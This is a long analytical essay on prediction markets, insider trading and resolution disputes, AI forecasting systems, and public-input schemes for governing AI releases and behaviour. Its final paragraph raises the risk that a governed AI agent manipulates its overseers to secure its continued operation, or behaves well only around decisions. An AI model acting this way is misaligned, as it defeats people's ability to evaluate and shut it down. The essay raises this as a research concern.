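The Kelly guarantee depends on money moving to the people who forecast best. Gomez-Cram and colleagues tested whether this happens on Polymarket, using data on 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. For each account, Gomez-Cram and colleagues kept the events, amounts, prices and timing of its bets but randomized which side it took on each event, repeating this 10,000 times. They classed the account's owner as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95 percent of the random versions.

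Only 3.14 percent of accounts passed. Some of those were surely lucky, but when the researchers tested them on a separate set of events, 44 percent passed again, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected from luck alone. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram writes that this small group is mainly responsible for moving prices toward the truth, and that everyone else's losses pay for it.

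That supports the idea that a market can identify experts without a committee, but the distribution of winnings supports it less well. Skilled traders and market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, took a little over 30 percent of all gains. The other 69 percent went to accounts whose profits the test could not distinguish from luck. Some of those account holders may be good forecasters who have made too few bets to show it. Still, after three years, a large balance on Polymarket was only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

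Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades and are more doubtful about skill. The top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of the profits, but one month's success only modestly predicted the next month's, and even this link may come from how the sample was formed. The winners tended to post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while the losers tended to accept the price on the screen. Much of the winners' advantage may therefore come from knowing how to trade.

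Someone also has to supply the money that the experts win. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades and finds that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". Market makers use what they earn from these bettors to cover their losses to better-informed traders. A release market that attracted only careful professionals would lack this income, so whoever ran it would have to pay for the forecasts directly.

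### Traders who already know

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The Justice Department alleges in *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* that Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the operation, had bet about $33,000 on Polymarket that it would happen and made about $410,000. Van Dyke asked the court to dismiss the charges (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026), and jury selection was set for 7 December.

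Other trades look similar. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a jump in bets on war an hour before the first American strikes. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets on military events won 52 percent of the time, which is hard to explain by luck or public information.

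Nobody knows how much insider trading there is. Nechepurenko reports that Mitts and Ofir estimate suspicious profits at $143 million, but they searched for large, well-timed bets that won, so their total will also include some lucky ones. Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders but could not say how many were false alarms. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners.

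Hanson would answer that insiders make prices more accurate, and the soldier's alleged bets did favour what was about to happen. An engineer at an AI company who bought incident contracts after seeing a bad safety test would likewise warn the public about something the company might have kept quiet. But if a price reveals a secret, everyone can see it, including the targets of a military operation or attackers looking for a model's weak points. The engineer would also be taking money from traders who couldn't see the test, and they might stop trading once they realised it.

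### Traders who can change the answer

Polymarket also takes bets on the temperature in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that users twice won money in April 2026 on unexpected jumps in the temperature recorded by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The French weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering. NPR (2026) reported that people in online forums suspected someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, and that a trader deleted their account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

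A month earlier, the journalist Emanuel Fabian had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Jerusalem. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, under rules that excluded intercepted missiles. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) recounts how bettors asked Fabian to change the report, circulated a forged message in which he seemed to agree, and then threatened his life and mentioned his family. One wrote that he stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. Fabian did not change the report and went to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

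An incident contract would put similar pressure on whoever decides whether a hospital was closed for 23 hours or 25, or whether an attacker used AI. It would also pay people to cause the incident. Suppose the company has released its model and trading continues through an automated market maker with b at $1 million, as before. A criminal who bought contracts until the price rose from 9 to 20 cents would make about $800,000 if an incident followed and lose about $130,000 if none did. Criminals already extort money from hospitals, but it would be perverse for a safety measure to give them another reason to attack.

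### Token holders who decide what happened

Kalshi's staff settle its markets. Polymarket leaves most of its rulings to UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders act as a court of last resort. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) and *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. Polymarket publishes a rule with each market that defines the event and often names the sources that will settle it.
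2. When the event has happened or the deadline has passed, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit.
3. Anyone may challenge the proposal within a set period, which can last from two hours to two days. If nobody does, the outcome stands. People challenge only about 1.5 percent of proposals.
4. If a dispute goes to a vote, UMA token holders first submit their votes in secret and then reveal them, so that they can't copy one another. This takes two to four days.
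5. Holders who voted for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

The weakness of penalizing "wrong" votes is that the only available measure of the right answer is how the other token holders voted. The system therefore pays people to predict the majority, weighted by tokens, as Bittensor's scoring does. UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain by it. But someone may already own a large share, and controlling a vote may take far fewer tokens if most other holders don't vote. If the penalty is 1 percent, a holder with $2 million of tokens and $1 million at stake in the result risks only $20,000 by voting dishonestly.

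Two disputes in 2025 brought this weakness to wide attention. In March, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. UMA's voters settled the market as "yes" although the two governments had signed nothing. One large holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the ruling went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. In July, the voters ruled that the black jacket and trousers Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore to a NATO summit were not a suit. People had traded more than $200 million on whether he would wear one, and many news outlets had called the outfit a suit.

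*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) confirms that large token holders can influence rulings. It also describes a market that failed without any cheating, because its rules allowed only one winner and the chess championship declared two. The minerals ruling looks like an abuse of concentrated votes, while the dispute over "suit" involved a real ambiguity that any judge would have struggled with. The term "AI-assisted attack" is at least as ambiguous, and the people betting on it would include companies whose assets are worth far more than a quarter of UMA's tokens would cost.

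### The market that never opened

Objections to markets on violence predate these events. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would forecast political and economic events in the Middle East. Hanson helped design it. Its website gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of what people might bet on.

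On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the plan at a press conference, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon resigned. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that opponents said the plan could even help terrorists, while supporters insisted that good forecasts required real money.

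The plan's supporters can fairly complain that the senators attacked a website's examples more than the forecasts the Pentagon wanted. Hanson later studied the press coverage and found that better-informed articles were more favorable to the project. Nobody held a vote or a poll before the Pentagon dropped it. But the market's designers had not asked for the public's consent either, and the promise of accuracy did not save the project when elected politicians objected. A forecasting scheme needs time to build a record, so this one needed acceptance before it could show any results.

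The public now tolerates sites where people bet on wars every day, but that doesn't show it has changed its mind about letting market prices guide a government. No government has asked people to accept this use of prices. The senators' worries about insiders and rewards for violence look more reasonable after the events of 2026 than they did to the market's defenders in 2003.

### Accuracy without bettors

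Servan-Schreiber, who has sold forecasting systems for 25 years, thinks the 2003 supporters were wrong about money. To settle a bet with the economist Justin Wolfers, he compared his play-money market with a real-money one on more than 200 American football games. In a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters, the play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. He also describes "prediction polls", in which people report probabilities and organisers give more weight to those with better records. In a tournament run for American intelligence agencies, the best of these amateurs, called superforecasters, outperformed professional analysts by 30 percent.

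Play money doesn't always produce accurate forecasts, as Optimism's grant forecasts, which were far too high, showed. Servan-Schreiber's successes came from forecasters who answered many questions over months or years, while Optimism ran a single round with 430 forecasters, most of them newcomers. A long forecasting record seems to be what matters, and a market can keep one without letting anyone buy influence.

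AI has now removed the need for a crowd as well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. Most of the specialised systems guide a general model through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which FutureSearch's system was asked whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7 percent chance after consulting 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster's estimate was 5 to 10 percent. A person can now get an answer like an expert's for a few dollars, though the agreement between these forecasts doesn't show that any of them is right.

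The release decision requires conditional forecasts of what will happen if the company releases the model and what will happen if it waits. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems were still behind the best humans and would probably improve gradually. A new test was months from completion.

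AI forecasters avoid one handicap of decision markets, because nobody has to refund them when an option is not chosen. They might also separate cause from correlation by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and changing only the decision within each one. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one move and see what that move caused.

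### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters who do well on elections and wars have done badly on AI, nearly always by underestimating how fast it would progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Alexander lists this forecast among the underestimates.

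One miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Forecasters also underestimated it in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3 percent that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of about 10 percent, and the experts about 25 percent.

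Across all the short-term questions the institute scored, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Wealth weighting in a market that gave more money to the best short-term forecasters would therefore not have settled the argument about AI's gravest risks. The institute has since started a standing panel of experts and superforecasters who make regular predictions about AI, which should provide more evidence.

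Some experts told Alexander that AI forecasts pose no special problem, and simple methods have sometimes worked. In October 2025, the institute extended a trend in test scores to project that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, which was close to what happened. Trends may be a better guide to AI than experts' sense of what is plausible.

Underestimating AI could badly distort the release forecast. Suppose the risk of a serious incident is 30 percent if attackers learn to automate their work with the model, and 2 percent if they don't. If traders think the chance of automation is 10 percent, they will put the overall risk at 4.8 percent. If the true chance is 60 percent, the overall risk is 18.8 percent. Forecasters may also underestimate how fast defenders can use AI to repair their systems, which would make the forecast too high. No record of past forecasts yet shows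 which mistake would be larger.

### What stakes are still for

Stakes were supposed to reward people for doing research and discourage those who hadn't done any from taking part. If anyone can buy a good forecast for $8, this argument for stakes is much weaker. A patients' group could get its own estimate of the risk from an AI release, and could compare several systems' answers alongside their published records, without owning any tokens or contracts. The nurse who knew about the hospital's generators had too little money to move the market price noticeably, but she could tell a forecasting system what she knows and see how much its answer changes.

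Betting for money still has one advantage over AI forecasters, because it can draw out facts that nobody has written down or told the AI, as the soldier's alleged bets did. But most people with secrets about an AI model are employees, and a company or a regulator could also get them to speak by protecting whistleblowers.

Where markets survive, AI may make them less equal. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) notes that many of Polymarket's biggest winners seem to be professionals whose software places thousands or millions of bets. One founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which suggests that a poor trader with good software can still get rich. But that opportunity should shrink as more people buy the same software, and a trader's budget will then matter more. A launch partner with $30 million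 at stake could buy 3.75 million forecasts at $8 each and run traders that respond within seconds whenever an opponent corrects the price.

If those traders all rely on the same few models, their bets will also share the same mistakes, and a busy market may contain only two or three independent opinions. Most AI forecasters run on models from the companies whose releases they would be judging. A forecaster could end up estimating how dangerous its own underlying model is, and the company that trained that model would have good reason to want a low estimate.

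## Public input on AI behaviour, and proposals to combine it with forecasting

A patients' group can use an $8 forecast to estimate how likely an AI release is to shut down a hospital, but people have to decide for themselves whether that risk is acceptable. A few AI companies and research groups have asked the public similar questions, mostly about how a model should behave. These exercises deserve the same scrutiny as the markets, because their participants may also be unrepresentative and their organisers can ignore the result.

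### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Starting from 21 examples, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.

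Software sorted the participants into two groups, each made up of people who voted similarly. Rather than simply counting votes, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to become a rule. One supported by 98 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one would score 0.69 and fail, even if about 88 percent of all participants supported it. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group would score 0.74 and pass.

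*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is broadly right, though the formula protects a large minority better than an ordinary vote would. It gives less protection to a minority too small for the software to identify as a group.

The researchers turned the winning statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

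The models did equally well on language and maths tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful but rated Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, a gap equivalent to it being preferred in 53 percent of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, and Anthropic's model refused to answer.

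On survey questions about politics, however, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as a model trained to be impartial might.

This comparison was much better controlled than Optimism's contest between forecasters and a council, because only the constitution differed. But lower bias scores don't show that the model followed its rules, which Huang and colleagues couldn't measure directly. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested whether models trained this way follow each of their principles.

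The researchers also kept a good deal of control. They chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, to match Anthropic's. They rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so, though today's AI agents could, since they can send emails. Anthropic still decided which constitution its products would use. It published a new one in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

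### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to bring public input into the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries who could read English, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

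An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience.

The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of responses, choosing at random would produce 50 percent agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data. That training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain why the model agreed with people.

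OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, some written by a researcher and some by an AI model. Internal reviewers adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody checked with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise affected a document that guides OpenAI's products, but the company decided on every change and was least willing to change its highest-level rules.

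OpenAI had a reasonable argument for reviewing the proposals. Someone judging a single political answer can't tell whether the rule behind it would also let a campaign manipulate millions of people. That justifies a review, but not making OpenAI the only reviewer. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among OpenAI's public feedback mechanisms.

Some larger exercises asked for people's views without letting them decide anything. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and later ran two smaller forums on generative AI. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says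 it never grew close to the scale that OpenAI's reach could support.

### Inclusive.AI and the distribution of votes

One of those OpenAI grants paid for Inclusive.AI, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. On the platform, people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote using tokens, as in a DAO. In experiments on the platform, the researchers varied how many tokens people received.

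*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports on 177 participants in two rounds. The 102 in the first round came from countries such as India, Bangladesh and Nigeria, and the 75 in the second were blind people living in the United States. They discussed an image of a female nurse and a male CEO, which OpenAI's DALL·E had produced for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They then divided their tokens among four options: keep the model as it was, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

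The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the vote. Two versions gave everyone the same number of tokens, and the other two gave 80 percent of the tokens to a fifth of the people. In each pair, one version counted every token as a vote and the other used quadratic voting.

Quadratic voting gives people with many tokens much less power than they would have with one vote per token. Suppose 100 people share 100 tokens, with 20 people holding 4 each and the other 80 holding a quarter of a token each. If every token is a vote, the 20 have 80 percent of the votes. Under quadratic voting, each of them gets √4 = 2 votes and everyone else gets half a vote, so each group has 40 votes. The 20 are a fifth of the people but still have half the power, and they have more if they can each pose as several people.

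*Inclusive.AI*, an early project report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, says that different voting arrangements produced different winners, but the published figures support this only weakly. The table shows how the blind participants divided their tokens between the two most popular options.

| Version of the vote | Track preferences | Add tags |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 28% | 33% |
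| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 32% | 34% |
| One token, one vote, equal tokens | 36% | 41% |
| One token, one vote, unequal tokens | 38% | 22% |

Only the last version reversed the order. It had 18 participants, and the effect of unequal tokens in this round was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the first round, tracking preferences came first in all four versions.

These percentages also average people's choices without weighting them by how many tokens each person had. They show whether people voted differently when tokens were unequal, but not whether the favoured fifth got the outcomes they wanted, which is what matters for stake-weighted decisions.

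The fairness ratings are more informative. People with equal tokens were almost a full point less inclined, on a five-point scale, to think the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes. Those who used quadratic voting rated the process 0.39 points fairer but gave it lower marks for participation and civil liberties. The researchers compared many ratings, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

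*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) asked 114 Americans how an AI model should summarise a video of a presidential debate. The most popular option in all four versions of the experiment was to give more specific facts. Participants with equal tokens rated political equality about 0.8 points higher than those with unequal tokens. Yet participants who used quadratic voting with unequal tokens were the most satisfied, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal tokens. Participants did not know which version they were in, which may have softened their reaction to inequality.

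Together, the experiments give some evidence that people notice and dislike unequal voting power, though they may still enjoy the process. But the researchers handed out the extra tokens arbitrarily. In a well-designed market, people would earn extra influence by forecasting accurately, and participants might mind that less. Researchers could test this by giving the extra tokens to whoever did best on an earlier set of questions.

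Neither paper reports that OpenAI changed a model because of the votes. A vote recorded on a blockchain can't alter a model on a company's servers, and some participants recognized that developers might not act on the votes. One blind participant wrote, "I am skeptical that developers will do the right thing," and mentioned commercial pressure and the effort of meeting disabled people's needs.

### What these exercises leave out

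Who is missing from a sample of 1,000 matters more than how small it is compared with the number of people who use AI. If organisers draw 1,000 people at random, the percentages will usually be within about 3 points of the whole population's. But Anthropic's exercise screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, at a time when about four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT. Although Inclusive.AI deliberately recruited people whom technology companies often overlook, 73 percent of its main sample had a university degree.

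The opinions people report also depend on how they are asked. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, so the spread could reflect the questions as much as changes in opinion. OpenAI's participants judged responses without weighing one principle against another, such as access to erotica against the safety of children, and they might have answered differently if they had.

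Discussion can help people weigh such conflicts, but it costs more. The debate-video experiment paid each participant $30, so paying 1,000 people would cost $30,000. An in-person assembly also needs travel, accommodation, expert witnesses and moderators. These costs are still small compared with a launch worth $30 million, but repeating them for every model update would be expensive.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that would help attackers. In an emergency, officials could act within limits an assembly had set beforehand.

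Above all, none of these exercises could force a company to do anything, or let participants decide whether it should release a model. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels (2024)* argues that companies and governments can commission democratic processes, but warns that commercial and international competition will hinder them. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also warns that online participation can attract many people without giving them influence.

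### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Eleven days later, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argued in the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) that the AI race would continue anyway. They proposed a citizens' assembly that would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

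They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose a lab gains 4 from slowing down if its rival does too, and 0 if the rival races ahead. If the lab races, it gains 3 either way. If p is the chance that the rival will slow down, the lab should slow down when 4p is greater than 3, so it needs to be more than 75 percent confident that the rival will do the same. Governments in Washington and Beijing face the same choice.

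On this view, competitors can cooperate without being forced to, but each needs good evidence that the others are keeping their word. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Evaluators could verify this, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds. An assembly that answers to none of the competitors would be a more credible witness.

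The weakest part of the argument may be the assumption that everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning. If a lead were worth 5 instead of 3, a lab would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, and a trusted witness wouldn't change that. President Trump seems to prefer winning. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, Hendrix reports.

Landemore and Tang answer that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Part of the dispute therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4, and racing is worth 5 but has a probability r of ending in a disaster worth nothing. Slowing down is then better when 5(1 − r) is less than 4, or when r is above 20 percent. An assembly would need some estimate of r, but forecasters have no record on catastrophes of this kind.

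"Pace" is also hard to define. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told a Japanese television programme that not everything needed to slow down. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating and should receive computing power meant for riskier systems. An assembly could endorse that principle, but someone with technical knowledge would have to decide which systems were safe.

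Another objection is that assemblies are slow. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites an OpenAI board member's warning of a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. In August, Landemore had already suggested a faster start, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to consult people around the world and draft a statement of what the public wants within months. People would then revise the draft in live online discussions, followed by national assemblies and a global one if time allowed.

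Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since the chatbots' users may not represent humanity. The models could also distort what people told them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society. Whoever controlled the model that summarised the answers would have much the same power as a market's gatekeeper.

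Landemore expects the final document to influence governments through reputation instead of courts, much as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Reputation may not be enough in a stag hunt, a cooperation problem in which a single defector can ruin the plan. According to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more generally to the attention that scholars such as Landemore give to temporary groups of randomly chosen citizens, and favours studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. This matters for Landemore and Tang's plan because a witness has to keep watching for as long as the slowdown lasts. A standing assembly with rotating members could do that, but nobody has yet held one on the pace of AI. Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens’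 Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) described a Global Citizens' Assembly that was being set up, but it was to start with climate change.

### A panel that consults forecasts

Forecasts could supply some of the technical knowledge that a panel lacks. In a less drastic version of Hanson's division of labour, the panel would choose the goal, look at the forecasts and then decide for itself.

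For the AI release, a panel drawn by lot might first discuss how much added risk it would accept in return for better software defences. It would then see forecasts of that risk from several sources, and could change its mind or ask about options that nobody had forecast. The panel would make the final decision, unless it were only advisory, in which case the company or legislature that appointed it would decide.

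Using several sources makes manipulation harder. Suppose the true added risk is 11 points, an AI forecaster estimates 10, a group of experts estimates 12, and a launch partner has pushed the market's estimate down to 5. The average is 9, but the median is 10. To move the median much further, the partner would have to influence a second source. A rich company could still try this by paying for favourable research or helping to choose the experts who brief the panel.

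If one of those sources were a decision market and the panel usually followed its price, the refund problem would remain. The organisers could instead pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that will resolve whatever the panel decides, such as the number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals next quarter. They could then ask the forecasters with the best records about the release. This would reward honest work on the questions they were paid for, but would give only indirect evidence of who was right about the release.

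Citizens' assemblies already hear from experts, and forecasting tournaments already score predictions, but there is no public report of anyone combining the two to decide whether to release an AI model.

### Equal betting budgets

To prevent richer participants from having more influence in a market, an operator could give everyone the same number of credits, ban deposits, and pay small cash prizes for accuracy. Good forecasters would gradually gain influence if credits carried over between questions, while resetting credits for each question would keep everyone equal. Decisions made by applying a rule to market prices would be final unless a legislature or panel kept the right to overrule them.

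In the earlier example, an investor with $100,000 who thought the risk was 15 percent instead of 9 could raise the price by about half a cent. In a market of 1,000 equal Kelly bettors, that investor and the nurse who knew about the hospital's generators would each move the price by only 0.006 cents. For the nurse, that is about twice as much as she could move it with her own $500. Equal budgets reduce rich people's influence but give little of it to the few people who know something important. To move the price further, the nurse would still have to persuade others or have won credits on earlier questions.

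A rich participant could also recruit people. To control a fifth of the credits in a market with 1,000 independent traders, a launch partner would need 250 accounts, which would cost $12,500 at the earlier price of $50 per verified identity. Choosing forecasters by lot would prevent the partner from filling the market with recruits, although the partner could try to bribe the people chosen.

Laboratory markets often give ordinary traders equal budgets, but no published trial appears to have used such markets to decide how an AI model behaves or whether a company releases it.

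### Predicting what a jury would say

Vitalik Buterin has proposed using competing AI models to answer questions that no later event will settle. The models predict how a human jury would answer a long list of questions, and the jury answers a random sample of them. The models that best match the jury's answers gain influence over how the remaining questions are answered.

Suppose a company wants to know which of 10,000 borderline requests its chatbot should refuse. Under Buterin's scheme, several AI models would answer every request before anyone knew which ones a jury would see. The jury would then discuss 200 of them. The models would earn more by agreeing with the jurors, who are chosen for their independence, whereas Bittensor's validators earn more by agreeing with the largest stakeholders. OpenAI's project also used AI to turn a small amount of public input into general rules, but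 it never took the results back to the public to be checked, a step that Buterin's scheme includes.

The jury would make the final decision on the 200 requests it considered, and the best models would decide the other 9,800. Whoever chose the jurors and wrote the questions would still have much control. A sample of 200 would also rank the models only roughly, since a model that would agree with the jury on 85 percent of all requests could easily score anywhere from 80 to 90 percent on the sample.

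A rich participant couldn't buy influence directly in this scheme, but it could build a better model or enter many versions in the hope that one got lucky. It could also cheat on requests the jury was unlikely to review. If only ten of the 10,000 requests affected its business, it could have its model answer those ten dishonestly and everything else well. A random sample of 200 would have only an 18 percent chance of including any of the ten. The organisers could reduce this danger by sending the jury more high-stakes requests, especially those on which the models disagreed.

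Deep Funding, a project that divides money among the open-source software that the Ethereum blockchain depends on, has tried this approach. Decisions about AI behaviour would be a harder test, because jurors from different countries might disagree far more about whether an AI should tell a cruel joke than programmers do about which software is useful. A jury could judge how much risk is acceptable in an AI release, but a model trained to predict the jury's opinions would not learn from them how likely an attack is.

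### Paying for a say, with a cap on what money can do

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme's *Resourced Authority* is the most detailed of these designs and the only one with a built-in means of enforcement. In their model, the public's decision produces a digital licence that lets an AI agent use a certain amount of computing power. Greater net support allows more computing power, up to the safety ceiling. The chips will not run the agent without the licence. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were free to ignore their participants' input.

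The agent needs more support to start than to continue. Suppose the operator requires a margin of 50 points to start and 20 to continue. In the earlier example, the five supporters had an influence of 100 and the objector had 36, so the margin is 64 and the agent starts. If the objector later raises the contribution to 55, the margin falls to 45, which is too low to start the agent but enough to keep it running. The objector would have to give more than 80 to stop it. Chandra and colleagues want to prevent the agent from constantly switching on and off, but the rule also gives an advantage to whatever is already in use.

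Their claim that the formula filters out wealth is too strong. A single objector who gave more than 100 units would have more influence than the five supporters, who gave 20 between them. In general, one person can match n people by paying n times their combined contribution. If 1,000 patients each gave $10 to stop an agent, a launch partner would need $10 million to match them, which it could afford if the launch were worth $30 million. Matching 10,000 patients would take $1 billion. Wide opposition therefore makes it very expensive for one rich participant to win alone.

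The partner could do it much more cheaply by paying 1,000 real people to contribute $10 each in favour. An identity check would not catch them, because their identities would be real. Contributions are made in a special governance currency, so an operator could give everyone the same amount and forbid trading. However, the model does not require equal balances.

Whoever certifies the safety ceiling can overrule the contributors. The rules must come from a regulator, a cooperative or the company itself, depending on who adopts the system. The design is a mathematical model that nobody has tested with real people.

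Chandra and colleagues say the main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who govern it. An AI assistant that thousands of people rely on every day could persuade them to pay for its continued operation, or behave especially well just before each decision. Panels and juries would face a similar risk if their members used the same company's chatbot to understand the question.
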